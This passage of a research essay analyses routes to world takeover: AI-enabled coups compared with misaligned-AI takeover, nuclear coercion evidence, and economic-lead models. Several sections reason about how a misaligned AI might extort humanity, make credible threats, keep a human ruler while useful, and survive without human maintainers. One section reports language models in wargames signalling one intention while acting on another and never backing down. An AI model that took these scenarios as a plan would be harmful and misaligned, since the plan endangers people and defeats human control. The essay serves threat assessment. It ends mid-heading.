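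In one respect, though, a coup could make world takeover easier. An elected president might be unwilling to start a preventive war, as Eisenhower was, and would have to answer to voters for starting one. A ruler who faced neither voters nor reluctant generals might accept the deaths it would cause. If a country already had the ability to disarm its rivals and lacked only the will, a handful of people could seize power and decide to do it.

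### Coups by people and takeovers by AI

Davidson thinks an AI-enabled coup and a takeover by misaligned AI would happen in much the same way, and that most of the report's scenarios would still work if the AI acted for itself. The two are most alike when the coup relies on secret loyalties, because in both cases an AI system pretends to serve its users while pursuing something else. Someone creates a secret loyalty on purpose, though, whereas misalignment arises unintentionally in training.

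A misaligned AI might need no willing human supporters, though it might need people to help it unknowingly. A coup needs at least one person who wants power, and the police can arrest that person. But a president or chief executive can switch off monitoring or order the purchase of robots on his own authority, whereas an AI would have to get these things by persuasion, deception or hacking.

A coup leader would have to trust his AI systems, because most people would oppose him and he couldn't easily use those people to monitor the systems. A misaligned AI could exploit that trust. In the discussion that followed the report, one participant argued that if the AI systems handed power to the leader anyway, this would be evidence that they were aligned, and a later AI takeover would be less likely. Another doubted this because a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place while he was useful,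 for instance in dealing with foreign governments. The handover would be strong evidence of alignment if the AI could already have ruled without people, but very weak evidence if it still needed them.

### Safeguards and who would control them

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code, and a company's security would have to hold even against its own senior executives. Governments would divide command of military robots so that no single person controlled enough of them to stage a coup, and each robot would have an off switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement. Several branches of government would have access to the most capable AI.

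Many of these measures, such as audits and better security, would also help against misaligned AI, but avoiding a single national AI project might not. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single project could reduce racing between developers, put more into safety and guard its systems better, even though it would make a coup easier.

Leaders could also adopt the safeguards and put their own allies in charge of them. One reader of the report suggested, without endorsing the idea, that politicians who took the danger seriously might install loyal supervisors at AI companies, move against people they disliked and speed up the race with China, so that any coup would at least be by their own side. Another reader replied that any given person is very unlikely to end up in power and that allies can turn on each other, so it is better to work with everyone else to prevent a coup. That is good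 advice, but leaders may not take it. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

Davidson and colleagues discuss leaders who try to remove safeguards. They answer that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, that other powerful people would resist losing their say, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came up. They also argue that as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, everyone has a reason to support strong protections. This argument weakens over time, because a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company may have a good idea who it will be. Most of these answers also assume that the leader visibly removes a safeguard, but a leader who appoints an ally leaves it formally in place.

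Suppose that five officials must approve any use of military robots at home, and that each has a 50 percent chance of refusing an illegal use. The chance that all five approve one is only 3 percent. If the president replaces four of them with allies who refuse 5 percent of the time, that chance rises to 41 percent, although the law still requires five signatures. So it matters who appoints the overseers. The report's proposal that courts, legislators and ideally allied countries oversee any centralised project would help, because a president can't usually replace all of them.

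In 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for public release because of its hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to find and fix weaknesses in important systems. This was close to Davidson and colleagues' earlier recommendation to strengthen critical systems before powerful hacking tools spread. But it also let one private company decide who could defend themselves first. That worried people who discussed the model's relevance to coups, and they expected plotters to try to pressure or infiltrate whichever company controlled access to the best AI.

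They also feared that small groups would use such models for a well-timed attack on digital infrastructure. On Singh's account, such an attack could matter a lot if it cut the government off from its army for a few hours and made officers think the government had fallen. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for plotters to stage a coup by hacking an army's weapons and turning them against its government. Better hacking doesn't give an army more robots, so until armies have many more of them, plotters with a model like Mythos would still need human soldiers who believed the coup would succeed.

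## Whether the power to destroy can be turned into the power to rule

Plotters without robots have to win over enough soldiers. An actor with a destructive enough weapon might hope to frighten people into obeying instead.

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence of whether the power to destroy can be turned into the power to rule. Since 1945 a few states have been able to destroy others, and they have often wanted things the others refused to give.

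### What nuclear-armed states gained from threats

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear-armed states get more from their threats than other states do, and found that they don't. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, gives a fuller version of the test, using 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened it with force, in words or by moving troops. Counting each challenger separately gives 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger never had to use force.

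Threats from nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and threats from other challengers 32 percent. Where only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After adjusting for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a 29 percent chance of success with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without. That difference could easily be due to chance, so they claim only that nuclear weapons add nothing to threats, not that they weaken them. They got the same answer when they compared arsenal sizes, and when they relaxed the definition of success to allow partial compliance and fighting with fewer than 100 deaths.

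Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to what coercion usually requires. A state can't use them to take a city intact or rescue hostages, and using them to punish a weaker country would cause an international backlash. The state making the threat would accept that backlash only if it had a great deal at stake, which it rarely does. Iran held American embassy staff from 1979 to 1981 despite the US nuclear arsenal. Afghanistan's rulers refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001, and nuclear weapons would not have helped the US find him.

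The ten successes come from only seven crises. Three of them come from one ultimatum that the United States, Britain and France jointly issued to the Bosnian Serbs in 1994, and two come from Soviet threats against Britain and France over Suez in 1956. A state threatened a nuclear attack, even by implication, in only two of the crises, Suez and the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why other studies disagree

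Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, examined crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against nonnuclear ones, and to do so in shorter crises. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that in crises between nuclear states, the state with the larger arsenal won more often. He argues that a state with more warheads expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and outlast its opponent.

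Both studies use the International Crisis Behavior data set, which wasn't designed to record threats. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 percent of its observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American planes rescued hostages in the Congo and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data set records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither had demanded anything of the other. Studies of coercion also often count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for the United States, even though the war happened because Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait.

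Beardsley and Asal also count a state as prevailing if its opponent drops the demands it was making. That mixes deterrence with compellence, and almost everyone agrees that nuclear weapons are good for deterrence. A would-be ruler mostly needs compellence, so counting successful defence overstates how much the weapons help with ruling.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
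| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 challenger-target pairs, 1918–2001 | Target meets every demand without the use of force | Nuclear weapons add nothing |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises with at least one nuclear state | Opponent makes concessions or drops its demands | Nuclear states do better against nonnuclear ones |
| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises between nuclear states | State achieves its goals in the crisis | The larger arsenal does better |

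Higgins et al. reanalysed Kroenig's result in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that it disappears under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the statistical model. As their title suggests, they think an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters more than its size.

In a blog debate, Kroenig (2013) criticized Sechser's data in turn. He complained that almost nothing in the data predicts success, and that the few patterns that appear suggest weak states coerce better than strong ones. He took this as a sign that something was wrong with the coding. A reader answered that the result for conventional strength was statistically significant in only one of the 69 models in the appendix. Kroenig replied that the challenger's nuclear weapons had a significant negative effect in 10 of 29 models, which he found just as bizarre.

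Another possible explanation is that the countries most afraid of the bomb give in before anyone threatens them. Suppose a nuclear state and a nonnuclear state each want something from 100 countries. Sixty give the nuclear state what it wants as soon as it asks. It threatens the other 40, the most stubborn, and 8 concede. Only 20 give the nonnuclear state what it wants as soon as it asks. It threatens the other 80, and 26 concede. A database of threats would show a success rate of 20 percent for the nuclear state and about a third for the nonnuclear state, even though the nuclear state got its way with 68 countries and the nonnuclear state with only 46.

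Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of such selection. If nuclear states made threats only over the hardest issues, a larger share of their demands than of other states' demands should have concerned territory or who governs a country. The share was smaller, at 51 percent compared with 72 percent. Their result also held in a model that estimated both who makes threats and which threats succeed. These checks help, but when a country quietly gives way before it is threatened, researchers may have nothing to record.

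The sample is also small. If the 49 threats by nuclear states were independent, ten successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 11 to 34 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because joint threats aren't independent. The data are good evidence that nuclear states don't usually get what they demand, but they can't rule out that the bomb helps a little, or helps a lot in unusual cases. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that studies disagree partly because nuclear crises don't all work in the same way, so the results depend on which cases a researcher selects.

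### Ten nuclear threats

These statistics don't directly measure how well nuclear threats work, since most of the crises had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) searched for cases since 1945 in which a state openly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon unless its demand for a change was met. They found ten such threats, two of them so vague or badly executed that they barely qualify. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. That success rate is higher than Sechser and Fuhrmann's book suggests, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent.

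Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed results to selection. In most crises, a target knows from the start that its opponent has nuclear weapons, and one that fears them enough gives way early. The targets that hold out are about as committed as their opponents, so the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to take it into account, so the side that can do much more nuclear damage should have a real advantage. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), the published version, makes the same argument.

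If they are right, a new weapon that AI helped develop might be better for coercion than the average nuclear weapon has been, at least when it was first revealed. But surprise wears off, and an actor who wanted to rule for decades would soon face people who had prepared for its demands.

The Cuban crisis is the most famous of the three successes, but both sides made concessions. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, write that at the most dangerous moment Kennedy concluded that nuclear superiority was "a fool's gambit". They think people who value superiority confuse weapons that prevent attacks with weapons that win concessions.

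The demands that succeeded were also modest compared with a demand for world rule. States withdrew missiles or artillery, held an election, stopped building a submarine base or let inspectors back in. Haiti's military rulers gave up power in 1994, but they returned it to the president they had overthrown, and American troops were already on their way. Nobody in these cases handed control of an independent country to the state threatening it.

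Japan is the exception. It surrendered to the United States in 1945, and the Americans then governed it for more than six years. This is the closest historical case of turning the power to destroy cities into the power to rule. Sechser's data exclude it because the two countries were already at war. But by August 1945 Japan had already lost its navy and most of its merchant fleet, and American bombers had burned dozens of its cities. The Soviet Union also attacked it between the two atomic bombings, and historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs contributed to the surrender. The occupation also required several hundred thousand troops at first, and the Americans kept the emperor on his throne and governed largely through Japanese officials.

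### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For the next four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some Americans wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, recounts that several hawks, including senior military officers, argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, an approach closer to compellence.

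The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, without threatening war, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and the Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal saved West Berlin. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

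Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics can't be used to judge whether the nuclear monopoly gave the United States any power to compel, because the earliest American threat they include is from 1961, more than a decade after the monopoly ended. Stalin might have been more aggressive if the United States hadn't had the bomb. He didn't shoot down the planes supplying Berlin, for instance, and he lifted the blockade after eleven months. Trachtenberg and others think the American nuclear advantage helped in crises of the early Cold War.

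The monopoly was also limited. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and its bombers would have had to fight their way to their targets. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response. So the case shows that a temporary monopoly on a terrible weapon isn't enough for world domination when the owner is a democracy with few of the weapons. It is much weaker evidence about an actor that could disarm its rival within hours and didn't mind the deaths.

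### How an AI's position would differ

Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons could give a state leverage if its other forces were too weak for its aims, if it had an enormous amount at stake, or if it would lose little by using the weapons. They think these conditions are very rare among states, but a misaligned AI could easily meet all three. It would have no army at first, its survival would be at stake if it expected its developers to shut it down, and it would have no allies or trade agreements to lose. Its threats might therefore be more believable than those of most nuclear-armed states.

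That would remove only one obstacle. Under the concession inequality, a target refuses even a threat that is certain to be carried out if giving in would be worse for it than the threatened harm. An AI that demanded control would be asking for far more than nuclear states have usually asked for.

Retaliation against an AI would also work differently. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that threatening cities won't stop a dictator who is indifferent to his people. An AI has no people of its own, but it needs computers. Goldstein revives Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that enemies publish "price lists" for their attacks. For an AI, the list might pair each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if the AI attacked that city.

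A threat to destroy an AI's computers would work only if humans knew which ones it depended on and the AI minded losing them. If its computing were split equally among 50 data centres, destroying one would remove 2 percent of its capacity, and the AI could still pursue its goals as long as copies survived elsewhere. Biological weapons, which might frighten a human enemy, would not harm the AI directly.

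An AI with nothing to lose would be harder to deter but also harder to trust. Governments would have little reason to give in to its demands if they expected it to attack anyway.

An AI might be able to turn the power to destroy into the power to rule if it could commit itself more firmly than people can. Engineers can copy an AI system, inspect it and test the copy in thousands of invented situations, whereas nobody can check a politician's intention to keep a promise this way. If engineers could read the AI's intentions reliably, it could prove both that it would carry out a threat and that it would stop once people had given in.

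Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the opposite, at least for now. Developers can't read the plans of the systems they train, and those systems may behave differently in an unfamiliar situation than they did in testing. Someone would also have to verify that the copy under inspection was the same as the one with the weapon, and that the AI wouldn't later change itself. These difficulties would affect promises of restraint more than threats, because an AI could make a threat convincing by carrying out a small part of it.

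### Electricity, chips and repairs

In 416 BC, Athens demanded that the island of Melos submit, and the Melians refused although Athens was far stronger. The Athenians besieged them, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. A reader in the debate over Kroenig's article rightly cited this as a failure of coercion. But Athens got the island anyway. It didn't need the Melians' cooperation because it could replace them, which it did by sending 500 settlers.

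An AI could outlast humanity only if machines could do the work that keeps it running. It stops as soon as it loses electricity. Its power stations need fuel and repairs, its cooling systems break down, and its chips wear out. New chips come from some of the most complicated factories ever built, which depend on suppliers in many countries. An AI that killed everyone today would probably run only until the grid failed. For this reason, RAND's extinction study included the ability to run without human maintainers among the conditions an AI would have to meet.

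On this view, an AI would need a self-sustaining robotic economy before it could kill humanity and survive. Building one would take years, and governments might notice in time to stop it. But they might not want to. If robots made factories more productive, companies would buy them willingly, and a robot that repairs power lines would not look like preparation for an attack.

Others reply that an AI could get by with much less. The survivors of a catastrophe could at first scavenge the equipment everyone else had left behind instead of making their own. Rooftop solar panels, for example, last 25 years or more. A few working robots might repair others and build crude new ones from salvaged parts, until there were enough to restart simple factories. Human chip factories are so complicated partly because companies compete on cost. An AI with plenty of time might be able to use slower methods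 that no company would find profitable.

The AI's electricity needs would depend on how much computing human-level work takes. Karnofsky assumed that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second. A modern data-centre chip can perform about ten times that number and uses roughly a kilowatt, so solar panels and batteries from a few houses could run about ten copies. If one copy needed 10,000 such chips, it would use about 10 megawatts, and the AI would need a small power station, cooling and a steady supply of spare parts.

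The number of surviving robots matters less than whether they can replace themselves. Suppose each robot builds an average of 1.5 working robots before it breaks down, with the number varying at random according to a Poisson distribution. A population that starts with one robot then dies out about 42 percent of the time. One that starts with ten dies out only about once in 6,000 times, because all ten lines have to fail. But if each robot builds an average of only 0.9, every population eventually dies out. A population that starts with a thousand would build about 9,000 more, on average, before the last robot stopped.

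Nobody knows whether the true number would be above or below 1. Robots built from salvage would probably be less precise than the originals, and each generation might be worse than the one before. Chips are the hardest part to replace. An AI could run on the existing stock for years, but if it couldn't make new ones before the old ones failed, it would stop running. A careful AI would therefore have a strong reason to wait before attacking, unless it expected humans to shut it down first.

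An AI could also keep some people alive to work for it. It could force them to work, as conquerors have often done, pay them, or give them orders through a company whose staff didn't know who was in charge. If it needed 5 million workers to run its power stations, mines and chip factories, that would be less than 0.1 percent of the world's population, so its dependence on human labour wouldn't protect everyone else. It would need many more people than that, though, because those workers would rely on others for food, medicine and spare parts.

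Workers who can run a power station can also shut it down. An AI with only a few robots would have to rely on some people to watch the others, and those people could refuse, as they can under a human dictator. While the AI depended on people, its threat to kill everyone would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the AI too. It could still make a believable threat to kill the inhabitants of a city it didn't need.

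An AI that depends on people would find it difficult to exterminate them but could still extort them, and it could use extortion to become less dependent. It might demand robots and chip factories rather than obedience. Each one that people handed over would make it easier for the AI to do without people, and so make its next threat more believable.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

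Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing national leaders in 21 games. The models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could signal one intention while acting on another.

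At least one side used a nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, although full-scale attacks on cities were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in to an opponent. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

The last result is very weak support for Sechser and Fuhrmann. The models faced no real losses, and they may well have detected that they were in a game. They were also trained on Schelling and his critics, so they may have been imitating what people write about nuclear crises. Other instructions, or other rules for deciding who won, might have produced different behaviour. Twenty-one games between three models can't show how a frightened government would respond to a threat, which is what the statistical studies tried to measure.

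The experiment is better evidence of how these models might advise a government in a crisis. Models that almost never back down would be dangerous advisers, whether or not threats work on people.

### What evidence would settle it

For states, more statistical work on the same cases is unlikely to help much, because there have been only about ten real nuclear threats. Archival research might help. If it showed that governments often gave way in private because they feared the bomb, before anyone had threatened them, the low success rate of open threats would matter much less. How far the nuclear record applies to future weapons depends partly on whether countries can still strike back after an attack by a state with much better AI. If they can, that state will probably face the same resistance that nuclear powers have faced since 1949. If they can't, Japan in 1945 is the closer precedent.

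Researchers have no record of nuclear threats by small groups to study. Criminals who lock the computers of hospitals and companies often get a ransom, but a victim can pay in a few minutes, while ruling requires people to obey for years. To judge whether a group that could kill millions could also govern, researchers would need to know whether it had enough loyal soldiers, or machines that could replace them.

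For a misaligned AI, the most useful evidence would be about maintenance. Engineers could measure how long a data centre and its power supply keep running without human help, which repairs still need people, and how many chip-manufacturing steps robots can do alone. If the data centre or its power supply would fail within a few weeks, an AI that killed its maintainers would soon stop working, so it would have to rule people before it could safely destroy them. If machines could maintain and replace themselves indefinitely, the AI could take over without anyone's obedience, by killing everyone and keeping what they had built.

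## Whether an early lead in AI grows or fades

Machines that could maintain and replace themselves would take years to build, so an actor ahead in AI today benefits fully only if its lead lasts that long. Technological leads have usually faded as others copied the leader. Some researchers expect AI to be different, because a country with better AI could use it to grow faster and extend its lead.

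### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, suggests in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by becoming much richer than everyone else. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

Countries' output has recently doubled about every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here includes robots that can do physical work, could change this because a country could spend its output on building more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers, and the growth rate would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

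He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k determines how strongly size increases growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current size. Suppose k is 0.02 and two countries start at sizes 2 and 1. The larger one then starts out growing at 4 percent a year and the smaller one at 2 percent.

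| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

In year 25 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down before then.

The smaller country reaches size 2 in year 25, so it is always 25 years behind. As growth speeds up, the same lag means a larger and larger gap in size. Davidson gives a similar example. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, a country that is 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large.

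### Trade and self-sufficiency

The first of four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the economies that matter are trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone else traded with each other but not with the US, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. With k at 0.02 and starting sizes of 1 and 3, the American share would fall from 25 percent to below 5 percent in 15 years. Davidson concludes that a country would first need more than half of world output.

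He thinks the US could plausibly get there. In his footnotes, he extrapolates from Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. US output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the US would produce a little over 70 percent of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds. This is weak evidence that one country can produce most of the world's output, because Britain's rise took 400 years and ended with less than a tenth of it.

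A group of countries could start above half. Davidson's rough figures for a bloc of the US, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5 percent. The bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left and no other country joined.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes its chip-manufacturing machines. Davidson replies that the damage might not last. Suppose a break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A US that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half. Its output would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or in about 11 days if it doubled every week. The US could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

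This reply assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. Suppose the US had 60 percent of world output, and a break cut its output to a third but only halved everyone else's. The two sides would then have equal output. Countries that already had ASML and Taiwan's chip factories might well lose less than a country that had to replace them.

### Copying and precedent

Davidson is least sure how to answer the third objection, that other countries can copy the leader. Japan and China did this during decades of rapid growth. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Buyers can also take chips and robots apart to learn how to copy them.

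The leader's own companies would help technology spread. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the US, so American AI companies could earn a lot by working with foreign manufacturers. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in Germany to build better robots in existing German factories. Both sides would profit, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

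For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many sales that US companies wanted to make, which would make Americans poorer in the short term. Davidson thinks this is most likely if a small group seizes power in a coup, or if the US and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian countries. Their export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction.

Followers might not be able to keep up by copying if AI did the leader's research. Suppose a follower's engineers need six months to take apart and reproduce one of the leader's products, and the leader makes ten years' worth of progress in that time. The copy would be obsolete before they finished it. But if the followers had AI that was nearly as good as the leader's, they could copy faster too, and they would start with more clues than the inventor had. Copying is therefore a much stronger reason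 to doubt that the lead would grow if the leader sells its best AI abroad or has close competitors.

The fourth objection is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to take part. Davidson gives four reasons they might take part anyway. They might accept the risk, as coup plotters do. They might share an ideology that no smaller faction could use to exclude the rest. AI might help them make binding promises. And if the group were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

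Davidson finds the points about ideology and government most convincing, but the one about government doesn't apply to a bloc of countries. The US produces about half the output of the bloc he describes, so its allies would have good reason to fear that the US would leave them behind next.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would.

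### What a dominant economy could do with its lead

An economic lead might fade once the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would keep its lead even after everyone had the same technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly everything, because others would have strong reasons to stop it.

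The Forethought essay also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI owned $1 trillion of factories and machines, and its rivals would take nine months to catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so to overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that outgrowing the world was more plausible than he had thought, because the company's AI might by then have improved well beyond the first AGI, but he still considers it unlikely.

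Even 99 percent of world output would not by itself give a country control over the others. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea has nuclear weapons and the US can't tell it what to do. A country with a dominant economy would still have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and its rivals might sabotage its AI projects first. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his argument.

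### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation assumes that growth speeds up with size. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Sytsma (2026), instead examines when an early lead would grow and when it would fade. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can't restore the balance in time for it to matter. Sytsma doesn't claim that this advantage would last forever or let the leader coerce anyone.

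His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three main gaps between them:

- the technology gap, which is how much better the leader's AI is
- the deployment gap, which is how much more the leader's economy uses AI
- the hardware gap, which is how much more computing infrastructure the leader has to run AI on

Some versions of the model also include a gap in ordinary capital, such as machinery and buildings. Together the gaps determine how much richer the leader is. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about 100 times as much.

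When there is plenty of hardware and the initial head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

If λx is negative, the follower's copying shrinks the technology gap. If λx is positive, the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. λz is negative in all his simulations because the follower gradually adopts AI too. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much AI use rises as AI improves.

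The lead fades only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, which makes their product 0.04. Each gap would then shrink by roughly a fifth a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so the lead grows. In that case, better AI leads to more use, which leads to better AI, faster than the follower can catch up. A lead can therefore grow even without an intelligence explosion.

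A shortage of hardware slows this process because the leader can't use more AI than its chips can run. But it can also protect the leader. A richer country can buy more hardware, use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. If μ measures how strongly the income gap increases hardware investment and λh how fast the hardware gap would otherwise shrink, the lead can grow when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

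This version of the condition assumes that investment in ordinary capital adjusts quickly.

This model easily produces extreme results because its gaps are logarithms. Each time a gap doubles, the ratio between the two sides is squared, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead might instead settle at a very large but finite size.

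### Four illustrative cases

Sytsma first gives the leader the same six-month head start in four invented cases and follows each for 20 years.

| Case | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Leads fade quickly, weak feedback, severe hardware limits | The two sides return to near equality |
| Stable gap | Leads fade at a medium rate, moderate hardware limits | A lasting but limited lead |
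| Development flywheel | Leads fade quickly, but use and quality strongly reinforce each other | A very large lead |
| Intelligence explosion | The technology lead reinforces itself, and AI is ten times as productive as people | A very large lead, reached quickly |

The gap stays stable only if hardware is scarce. In that case λx and λz are both −0.15, so their product is about 0.02, which is less than β × ρ, at 0.08. With enough hardware, the lead would grow. A breakthrough that let AI run on far fewer chips might therefore turn a stable lead into a growing one.

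### What 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half of them, he assumed that investment in ordinary capital responds quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half that it responds slowly. He drew most of the other values at random from wide ranges. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result after 20 years.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more |
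|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 3 months | Slow | 24 | 38 | 39 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20 | 27 | 53 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22 | 33 | 45 |
| 12 months | Fast | 21 | 23 | 57 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 24 months | Fast | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20 | 21 | 58 |

The lead grew in almost four fifths of the runs, but in many of them it was still small. In the runs where it grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

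A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, because the conditions for fading don't depend on the size of the initial lead. The longer head start mainly made the gap more likely to reach 100-fold within 20 years.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, most of all the range for λx, so they are not probabilities. λx was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five draws in eight, and in this model a positive λx is enough to make the lead grow. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. In another 80, the main cause was reinvestment in hardware, and in the last two it was the feedback between use and quality.

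About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λx, so roughly 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If λx had been positive in only a quarter of runs and these rates had stayed the same, about 24 percent of all runs would have reached a 100-fold gap, instead of 51 percent.

The upper limit of 0.50 relies on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that improvements in AI software are now equivalent to doubling the available computing every six months. He assumes that automating AI research would make this improvement four times as fast, that half of it would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress would remain after the follower's copying. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and about two draws in five would be positive instead of five in eight. The calculation also treats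 λx as the speed at which the technology gap would widen, but in the model that speed is λx multiplied by the size of the existing gap. The two match only if the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The model omits some of Davidson's main concerns. It assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that the AI's owners never lose control of it. It also treats all output as one good and leaves out trade in goods between the blocs, so it can't show what happens when each side depends on the other's chips or machines.

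### What the follower could do

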